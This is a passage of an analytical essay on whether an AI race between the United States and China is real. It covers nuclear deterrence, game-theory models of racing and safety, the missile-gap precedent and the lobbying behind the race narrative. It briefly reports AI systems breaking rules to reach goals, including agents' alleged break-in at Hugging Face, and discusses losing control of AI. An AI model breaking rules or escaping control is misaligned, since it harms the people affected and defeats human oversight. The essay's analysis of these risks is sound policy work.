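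Arbel and Tokson accept that some technologies spread slowly. Few countries or companies have acquired stealth aircraft or extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips, even after decades, because these technologies depend on factories, huge investments and skills learned through practice. This exception matters more than Arbel and Tokson allow, because advanced AI chips depend on that kind of lithography and a country that steals a model still needs chips to run it. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, estimates in the Foreign Affairs article *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 percent. With identical models, American companies could run roughly seven times as many automated researchers as Chinese companies.

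Theft would still remove much of the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level can withstand the most capable state hackers. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. Aschenbrenner agrees that Chinese spies could easily steal from American laboratories, and concludes that the laboratories need much tighter security. The sceptics infer instead that nobody should count on a long lead. Tighter security becomes a more realistic answer if AI helps defenders more than attackers.

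Both sides of this debate can cite the atomic bomb as a precedent. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, who expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if Americans build superintelligence. He argues that unless the advantage were immediately decisive, America would lose its monopoly, as it did with the bomb. The institute's Sam Roggeveen replies that being first to the bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, though perhaps much less in the Cold War. America was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe or building its own bomb. A country with a temporary monopoly gains lasting control only if it is willing to use that monopoly ruthlessly before it ends.

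### Whether AGI could defeat a nuclear power

China's nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle to turning an American lead in AI into dominance. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, explains why in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To escape retaliation, a country with AGI would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of those launched afterwards. Without that ability, even enormous wealth would not help much. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

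A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers at almost the same moment, and nobody could test it beforehand. If the defender has 200 hidden weapons and each independently has a 1 percent chance of surviving, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one survives.

The defender would also adapt. It could add decoys, choose routes at random and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. If missile defence became nearly perfect, the defender could deliver bombs by underwater drone or smuggle them into the attacker's cities. Fearon relays a suggestion that countries could move their submarines to large inland lakes if they worried about AI finding them at sea. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, so hackers would struggle to disable them.

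But the weapons' chances of survival might not be independent, because one attack on a shared system could disable many of them at once. Amodei suggests that AI might hack the satellites that detect missile launches or manipulate the people who operate the weapons. A country might even fall to surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment when a nuclear response made sense. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But he objects that if we can assume AI will have any power that physics allows, no policy looks safe, including racing, because nobody could trust their own government with such an AI. Amodei accepts that deterrence may survive but considers the stakes too high to rely on it.

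Fearon has the better argument about lasting dominance, because an attacker would need near certainty that it would not lose a city, and even superintelligence might be unable to provide that without a test. But he accepts that the first country to use AGI well might seize territory that a nuclear rival does not consider vital, and he names a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could matter. His argument also depends on the defender having time to adapt, and very rapid AI progress would reduce that time.

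False beliefs about AGI could be dangerous even if Fearon is right. In another chapter of the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders think a technology can do. A government might attack first if it wrongly believed its nuclear weapons were about to be neutralised by a rival.

### Invention against widespread use

Kahl doubts that either country will win, because they have different strengths. He expects America to keep its lead in the most advanced AI services while China spreads cheaper models abroad and builds AI into machines and infrastructure. He and Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND had earlier counted at least five races, including the adoption of AI by national security organisations and by the wider economy. They argue in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that a country does not win the other races by reaching the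 frontier first.

*America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026), published by the Stimson Center in Washington, argues that using AI widely matters more than inventing it. It cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found in a book on earlier technologies that great powers usually gained more from spreading an invention than from small improvements at the frontier. China has 18 fully automated port terminals and is building 27 more, and 260 of its hospitals use DeepSeek. In surveys, 72 percent of people in China trust AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States, which should make adoption easier there than in the United States.

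These figures show that China can put AI to work, but not how much it gains from doing so. Klaassen and McDonald report that only 40 percent of American and European firms have integrated AI into their work, but they give no Chinese figure. They also assume that AI will spread like earlier technologies. Aschenbrenner's automated engineers could design factories and direct the robots in them, which electricity couldn't do, so a lead in invention might turn into a lead in use much faster than in the past.

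Somebody would still have to build the first of those robots. China has about 105 million manufacturing workers and America about 13 million, so China might mass-produce a new drone sooner than the country that designed it. An American lead in AGI would be safest if AGI could quickly make up for America's smaller industrial base.

### The case against racing

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is against a country's own interests. They define racing as letting the goal of building AGI first drive nearly every decision about advanced AI. For most of their argument, they accept that AGI may come soon and would give its owner a decisive advantage, but they think the dangers of racing, including nuclear war and loss of control over AI, outweigh that advantage.

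Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it more plausible that dominance would require a wide lead in AI. People who favour racing seem to imagine instead that at some level AI will overpower anything even slightly weaker. If AI progress came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A rival that saw the gap widening could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres before it was too late.

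Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's most important objection applies even if an intelligence explosion happens. A country has a decisive advantage only while it controls its AI. The rapid progress that might put America far ahead of China also makes losing control more likely, which could leave neither government in charge. The size of this risk depends on how hard it is to make powerful AI follow its owners' intentions, which nobody knows. They conclude only that lasting dominance is less likely than supporters of racing suggest, and they call none of their reasons conclusive.

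Someone could accept all of this and still want America to compete, because a gradual advantage would bring a richer economy and better weapons, and might decide a war over Taiwan. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that better AI would bring substantial benefits, but they don't count pursuing them as racing, because there would be no end point and the country that fell behind might catch up. That is partly a matter of definition, since a government that wants a better army won't care whether its effort counts as racing.

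The size of the advantage affects which risks are worth taking. Even a temporary lead would justify spending on research, chips and power stations, and Arbel and Tokson support an industrial policy of that kind. But a temporary lead is a much weaker reason to risk losing control of AI, because a country that fell behind could still recover. If the advantage were gradual, every extra month of lead would be worth something, so the two countries could compete for decades without either feeling safe enough to stop.

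### What the evidence of 2026 changes

The first step of Aschenbrenner's argument looks much stronger than it did when he published it in 2024. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was writing all or almost all of the code for some people, including engineers at his own company. He added, in a passage Lockwood quotes, that AI might be only one to two years from building its successor autonomously. By September he thought AI had begun to do much of that work. Amodei sells these systems, but he also called for a slowdown that month, which makes it less likely that he was promoting them.

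Evidence for the second step, a large speed-up, is weaker. The best American score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 161 in April to 174 in November, a pace of about 22 points a year, or 1.6 times the usual 14. Measurement error, better chips or larger training runs may explain part of the increase. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal less than ten months of ordinary progress. Sceptics can reasonably argue that if AI already does much of the work and progress is only 1.6 times as fast, something else must be limiting it, though believers can respond that the feedback loop has barely started.

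Whether the first country gains lasting dominance also depends on when AGI arrives. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, forecast in 2025 that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Amodei thinks China is several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips. If both are right, the decisive period will come while America still has far more compute, and nuclear powers will have little time to protect their weapons against new kinds of attack. A later date would give China time to build its own chips and make more use of its factories and electricity. An early date therefore strengthens the case that being first matters, but it also makes America more likely to be first whether or not it hurries.

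The stakes can rise in this way even if China is not yet competing for AGI. If Beijing is still concentrating on adoption, America can use some of its lead to work on safety. But the six-month delay Aschenbrenner had in mind would use up at least two-thirds of the present lead, and possibly all of it.

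## How could talk of a race produce one?

In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton used a bank run to explain what he called a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that comes true because people act on it. A sound bank can repay all its depositors over time, but not all at once. If a rumour spreads that the bank is about to fail, people rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Each depositor acts sensibly, given what the others are doing, and the failure then seems to prove that the rumour was right.

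### From belief to apparent proof

An AI race could begin in much the same way.

1. American leaders come to believe that China is trying to reach AGI first.
2. They speed up their own AI development, loosen safety rules or restrict China's access to chips.
3. Chinese leaders see this, conclude that America wants to dominate them, and put more money and compute into AGI.
4. American leaders see the Chinese effort and treat it as confirmation of what they already believed.

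The process can stop at any step. Politicians may talk about a race and change nothing. Beijing may lack the chips to respond, or may build chip factories instead of pursuing AGI. The last step requires American leaders to overlook their own part in causing the Chinese effort, but that is a common mistake. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed in the 1970s that leaders who know they mean no harm tend to assume everyone else knows it too, so they mistake a rival's precautions for aggression.

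In a 1978 article, Jervis argued that the security dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence. A fortress doesn't threaten a neighbour, but a tank can be used to defend a border or cross it. AI resembles the tank because a model trained to find flaws in software can help a country repair its own systems or break into someone else's. It is still unclear whether AI will favour attackers overall.

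In a security dilemma, two countries that both want peace can arm against each other because neither can be sure of the other's intentions. Unlike a self-fulfilling prophecy, this requires only uncertainty, not a false belief. Race talk could worsen a dilemma that would have existed anyway. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* describes how the talk could add to Chinese fears, and how China may act pre-emptively if it takes the threat of Western domination through AI seriously.

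Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that race rhetoric and a real race could both encourage corner-cutting on safety and governance and raise the risk of conflict. Some of this harm needs no response from China, since a government that drops a safety rule because it thinks China is racing has already accepted the extra risk. *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, which drew on their work, argued that race thinking makes precautions and cooperation less likely whether or not the race is real.

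But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the rhetoric also reflected real changes in strategy, including companies' competition for scarce researchers and China's announcement of ambitious goals for global leadership. They looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. By 2026 the worry that talk of a race could produce one had spread well beyond specialists. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a collection of essays whose contributors think the race framing's accuracy matters less than its power to become self-fulfilling.

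### A two-country game

A simple game shows when a story about a rival can change what a government does. Two countries each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives the payoff to one country, and the other country faces the same table.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

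Racing alone is worse for a country than mutual restraint here because a hurried project might cause an accident or a war. Holding back alone is the worst result, since only the rival gets AGI.

Let q be the probability that the rival races. Holding back is then worth 4(1 − q) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − q) + 2q, or 3 − q. Holding back is therefore better when q is below one third.

Suppose each government initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other will race. Holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both hold back and each gets 4. Then a story spreads that the race has begun, and both raise their estimate to 50 percent. Holding back is now worth 2.0 and racing 2.5, so both race and each gets 2, although neither government has become greedier or more hostile. Each can now point to the other's behaviour as proof that the story was right, and neither can safely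 stop alone.

The story would produce a race even if only one government believed it. If America raced because of a false report about China, Chinese leaders could see the American effort, and their estimate of the chance that America was racing would rise to nearly 100 percent.

Suppose the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, because the winner gains so much that the risk is worth taking. Racing is then worth 5 − 3q, which is always more than the 4 − 4q from holding back. Both countries race even if each is certain that the other will hold back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a result that both like less than mutual restraint. A story that the rival is racing doesn't change what either country does, because both would have raced without it.

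Whether such a story can start a race therefore depends on whether leaders prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. People who expect racing alone to bring lasting dominance at a tolerable risk will say leaders do prefer it, while those who think a hurried AGI project could easily escape control will say they don't, or at least shouldn't.

### Which game the two countries are playing

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, give a rule for distinguishing the two games. AGI is worth A to the country that gets it first and B to the other. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious one still gets there first with probability x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country also imposes a cost c on both, which covers dangers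 such as uncontrolled AI and war. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival is cautious. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner and 40 to the other country, and x is 25 percent. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent, so it gains a quarter of the 60-point difference, or 15. If the shared cost is 10, both countries accelerate regardless of what the other does. If the cost is 20, they are in a coordination game, where mutual caution is stable as long as each trusts the other enough.

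Under their payoffs, caution is the better choice as long as the chance that the rival accelerates is below 1 − g/c, where g is the gain from accelerating and c is the cost. With a gain of 15 and a cost of 20, the threshold is 25 percent, so a side needs to be more than 75 percent confident that its rival won't accelerate.

Claims about the value of winning can do more damage than claims about the rival. If both governments believe that AGI is worth 140 to the winner instead of 100, the gain from accelerating rises from 15 to 25, which exceeds the cost of 20. The coordination game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, where even perfect reassurance about the rival's plans would no longer help. The claim that the winner gains lasting dominance could therefore start a race even if nobody exaggerates what China is doing.

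Talk of AGI arriving soon can have a similar effect. Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose a pace and keep it until AGI arrives, which could happen in any year. Suppose the net gain from accelerating is 5 points. If the chance of AGI each year is 10 percent, caution is stable only if its yearly payoff before AGI arrives is about 0.6 points higher than that of acceleration. If the chance is 50 percent, the payoff has to be 5 points higher. That is hard to achieve, because the country that moves faster will usually have better AI to sell and use in the meantime.

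The main weakness of the RAND model for this question is that it assumes both governments have the same view of the benefits and risks. It can compare a world where both governments believe in a huge prize with one where neither does, but it cannot show how the belief spreads from Washington to Beijing. Abraham and colleagues leave differing perceptions for future work.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that America and China are not in a prisoner's dilemma. They accept the assumptions behind the case for racing, which are that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally to survive. They show that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they warn that a rival might attack the leading country's data centres and that very rapid progress would make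 AI harder to control. They add that the few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow their own government, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. In their illustration, mutual restraint pays 10, racing alone pays 2, mutual racing pays 1 and holding back alone pays 0. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice unless the chance that the rival races is above about 89 percent. Race talk would therefore have to be extremely persuasive to start a race, and inspections could give each side enough confidence to hold back even if they were far from perfect.

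Another example in the same paper gives a much lower threshold. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It goes ahead because it thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. It would stop only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent, so a story that raised its estimate from 5 to 20 percent would change its decision. The threshold is lower because this example leaves out the dangers of war and of tyranny at home.

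A story about China is less likely to push leaders into a race the more dangerous they think racing is. Public warnings about superintelligence could therefore make a race less likely, even without building trust between the two countries.

Trust would still be hard to establish. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary civilian AI, since it would need the largest data centres. But the largest data centres belong to companies that sell AI to the public, so outsiders might mistake the project for a company preparing its next product. This is a new form of Jervis's problem of telling attack from defence. Katzke and Futerman accept that detection would become harder if developers could split training between many sites or needed much less compute. They still think a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of inspection.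 *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

In another version of the game, nobody should race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes whether people are racing from whether racing is good for them. She imagines rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing another city do it is a poor reason to join in. If the payoff when both countries race fell from 2 to −1, holding back would be better whatever the rival did. Governments that misjudged the danger might race anyway, so a race can be real even if it is in neither country's interest.

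Governments may have choices besides racing and waiting. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a one-time choice in which America and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Race talk could also make sabotage seem more justified.

### Hostility and safety

Talk can also make an existing race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

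A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ.

- To win, the follower has to cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ. Since that is also its chance of success, winning this way is worth about s − Δ to it.
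- If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s.
- The follower therefore cuts its safety level to win only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which means that s is greater than Δ/e.

The leader can choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ/e), or 1 if that is lower. Any more caution would tempt the follower to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. If enmity rises to 1, its safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 percent, even though neither team's technology has changed. In terms of this model, a politician who describes a rival's success as the end of freedom is raising enmity.

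Exaggerating how close the rival is would do similar harm. Safety is proportional to the lead, so a leader that wrongly thought its lead had halved could halve its safety level.

More accurate information doesn't always help, however. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any capabilities, each team knows only its own, or every team knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two teams. Capabilities are drawn from a range, and the weight of capability is the top of that range. A higher weight means that skill matters more and cutting corners helps less.

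| Enmity | Weight of capability | Risk of disaster: no information | Risk: own capability known | Risk: all capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is never more dangerous than private or full information, and it is usually much safer. A team has reason to gamble if it knows it is weak, and to hurry if it knows a rival is just behind. But the claim in the paper's abstract that danger increases the more teams know about one another is too strong. When enmity and the weight of capability are both low, full information can be safer than private information, as the top row shows.

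This is compatible with the idea that openness builds trust, because the two arguments concern different kinds of information. Inspections can prevent a race by showing that a rival is holding back. Once both sides are racing, knowing precisely how close the other is can make each side more reckless.

The number of teams also matters. With full information, an enmity of 1 and a capability weight of 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 42 to 67 percent. So hostile competition among American companies could erode safety even if China had no AI industry. Abraham and colleagues point out that the model doesn't account for what motivates teams to invest. The model is therefore better evidence that hostile talk makes a race riskier than that hostile talk starts one.

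### The missile gap

The best-known precedent is the missile gap, a false American belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles sometime in 1960, and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962.

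John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted it existed, partly because spy planes had found little sign of it, but he kept most of the evidence secret. In September 1961, after the first satellite photographs, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four missiles ready to fire, and the United States had several dozen.

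The correction did not stop the American build-up. Kennedy had already expanded the missile programme, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles alone. That year Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and then Johnson, said that America would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He also said that each side had reacted to the other's build-up. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, so the gap imagined in 1960 had become real.

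The false estimate of a missile gap was only one cause of the arms race. The Soviet Union was building missiles before any American politician mentioned a gap, and its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave it another strong reason to build more. The missile gap is therefore good evidence that exaggeration can enlarge an arms race between countries that are already rivals, but much weaker evidence that talk can start one between countries that are not.

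The comparison with AI also fails in other ways. Khrushchev encouraged the false belief, whereas China's government has not claimed to be ahead in a race to AGI. Americans in 1960 thought they were behind, but those who describe an AI race today mostly warn that a rival close behind could overtake them. Nuclear missiles had no consumer market, whereas private companies would build better AI models for their customers even if neither government cared who was first.

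A false belief about AI may also be harder to correct than the belief in a missile gap, because satellites could count launchers but can't show what a government intends to do with a data centre. The missile build-up continued even after photographs had disproved the gap, so a race based on mistaken beliefs about Chinese intentions could be very hard to stop.

### What a race could cost

Matthew Rendall, writing with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, identifies three dangers in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*: a rival could overtake the country that started the race, the race could cause a war, or humanity could lose control of AI.

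The country in the lead, for now the United States, faces the greatest danger of being overtaken. If American talk of a race drew China into one it would otherwise have avoided, the United States would have risked its lead by creating a more determined competitor.

A race could lead to war in several ways. It would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, which might tempt some of them to give AI a role in decisions about nuclear weapons. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might expect to win the same war. And a country that feared a permanent defeat might attack while it still could. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its own territory.

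Rendall and his co-authors give reasons to doubt that a country would start a war to stop a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power over its data centres would be extremely risky. They think an attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Katzke and Futerman add that a leading country gains little from racing if spies can steal its work, but that keeping the work secret gives its rival a stronger reason to use force.

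A race also makes it more likely that people lose control of AI. It leaves safety research with less time, money and staff, and encourages secrecy that makes the research harder to share. Rendall and his co-authors quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind. Some AI systems already break rules to reach their goals. The paper cites the investigation of a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

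One advantage of going faster could be more stable relations. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments can't tell how close their rivals are. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten that period. This is a reasonable response to the risk of war through miscalculation, but it does little about loss of control, since it also leaves less time to learn how to manage the technology.

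Even committed rivals have a reason to reduce the danger of losing control of AI, because an AI that escaped from one country could harm the other. Rendall and his co-authors note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think America could similarly share methods for keeping AI under control, which would protect both countries and signal that it did not want a race.

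## How did the race narrative take hold in Washington, and what did it change?

American fear of losing an AI race to China dates from July 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Over the next nine years, the race narrative spread from technology companies and defence contractors to congressional commissions and two presidents. Its effect on policy is harder to trace, because many people who cited China already wanted the same policies for other reasons.

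### From a Chinese plan to American chip controls

Booz Allen Hamilton, a defence contractor, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, responded to China's plan with a sponsored article in The Atlantic. The article described a technological contest at least as important as the space race, according to Transformer's history of the narrative. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, told a Washington conference that under the plan China would catch up by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate the AI industry by 2030. The plan aimed only to lead in some technologies by 2025.

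That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. The New Yorker reported the conversations and quoted an official who concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". No public evidence of such a project has appeared since.

Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese face recognition in 2018, at a hearing on the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The political consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and some politicians wanted to break Facebook up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that a break-up would strengthen Chinese ones. Two years earlier, he had jogged through Tiananmen Square while trying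 to win the Chinese government's favour.

Military suppliers used the same argument to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, said that either America would own AI or China and Russia would. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Transformer puts Palantir's contracts at up to $10 billion.

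Congress gave the narrative official standing through the National Security Commission on AI, which it created in 2018. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In 2021 the commission reported that the United States was unprepared for Chinese competition. It called for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment and five times as much Pentagon spending on AI.

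People with the same outlook soon held jobs that let them carry this out. Jason Matheny, a commission member and the founding director of Georgetown's CSET, went to work at the White House, as did Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, also formerly of CSET. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the October 2022 chip controls largely to this group. That is good evidence that ideas about Chinese AI affected policy, although the Biden administration's official reason for the controls was mainly military and did not depend on anyone reaching AGI first.

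### AGI enters the argument

The race to AGI became a common theme in Washington only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some officials came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Their private comments suggest they meant it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an Axios report that President Biden's senior staff also worried about misinformation and lost jobs, but that every private conversation came back to keeping China from reaching AGI first.

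The Biden administration remained open to regulating AI despite the race narrative. In 2023, Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In his farewell address, he called for safeguards and insisted that America, not China, must lead in AI.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made it its first recommendation that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners who promoted the idea, was also an adviser to Palantir's chief executive and later became an under secretary of state. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied within days in a post titled "China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites among the main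 criticisms of the narrative. Congress has not created the programme.

### DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. The next day Wang told him in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on 26 January, and the following day Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Trump said the model was a wake-up call for American industry.

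Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that DeepSeek's R1 showed Trump had been right to do so. R1 gave the administration a better argument for the decision, but it cannot have been the reason, because the Republican Party had promised six months earlier to revoke the order, complaining that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

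When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan that spring, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal. Google asked for federal rules to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic urged the government to remove barriers to using AI quickly, and warned that a shortage of electricity could force American developers overseas. The plan, published in July 2025, called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, more government purchases of AI and pressure on states not to pass their own rules.

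By 2026 Trump was citing the race as a reason not to slow down, even as he said America was winning easily. In August he said the country was "way ahead" of China and that regulation must let American companies keep leading, according to IANS's *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). The following month Elon Musk and Altman backed Amodei's call to slow AI development. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, accepted that AI needed some guardrails, but told reporters that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. Superville and Tang also quote Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, who wanted action to slow the pace. Better measurements of the gap would probably not settle this dispute, because people can argue for hurrying whether they want to protect a wide lead or avoid losing a narrow one.

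### What the promoters gained

Transformer's history draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper that its reporter wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. The paper traces how the technology industry used the race narrative to promote policies such as export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. It uses historical evidence, comparing testimony, advertisements and policy submissions with the contracts, investments and government posts of the people behind them.

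| Promoter | What it wanted in the name of the race | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, formerly Facebook | No break-up, few limits on its products, no patchwork of state AI laws | Freedom to keep its size and business model |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More military spending on AI | Defence contracts |
| OpenAI | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, freedom to train on copyrighted work | Lower costs and more customers |
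| Andreessen Horowitz, Andreessen's investment firm | Defeat of California's AI safety bill | Fewer rules for the companies it owns shares in |
| Nvidia | Freedom to sell chips abroad | Chip sales |
| Anthropic | Tighter limits on chips for China | Weaker Chinese competitors |

The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticizes large technology companies, calls the arms-race framing a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage. Several promoters of this framing have close links to the Trump administration. Sacks has invested in Palantir and Meta, Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was a managing director at Scale AI. Altman and Karp each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

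These interests explain why companies would repeat the narrative, but they don't show that the companies disbelieve it. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after he published Situational Awareness. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. He profits when other people accept his forecast, but someone who sincerely expected a huge build-out of AI would also invest in those industries.

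A willingness to give something up is a better sign of sincerity. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, yet in 2026 he called for a slowdown that would delay his own company's products. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its models to companies under Chinese control and lost some revenue as a result. Transformer accepts that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns. Biden's officials are the strongest example, because they had no obvious product to sell.

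The critics also have interests. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the centre where the article's writer is a resident journalist. As Open Philanthropy, it funded CSET and RAND, two organisations that Transformer credits with shaping Biden's approach, and gave OpenAI $30 million. The same foundation has paid for research that supported the narrative and journalism that attacks it. That makes it hard to attribute either to the funder's wishes, though a publication worried about catastrophic risks has an obvious reason to attack an argument that companies use against safety rules.

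### The argument against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He asks whether deregulation would make a country safer if the race were real, without judging whether it is. He thinks it could only if any lead from deregulation would last, regulation slowed innovation substantially, and the benefits of speed outweighed its dangers, and he rejects all three claims.

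On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. Percentages of this kind are a poor measure, but estimates in months also show a short lead. A short lead reduces the gain from deregulating, but it also means that a modest delay could erase the lead.

Regulation's effect on America's lead depends on whether it delays releases or research. If a testing rule holds back every release by a month but lets research continue, America's public models lose one month of their lead, however many releases follow. A rule that slows research by 10 percent sets progress back by more than a month every year. Most proposed safety rules cover testing, reporting and security, and look more like the first kind, though they take up some researchers' time.

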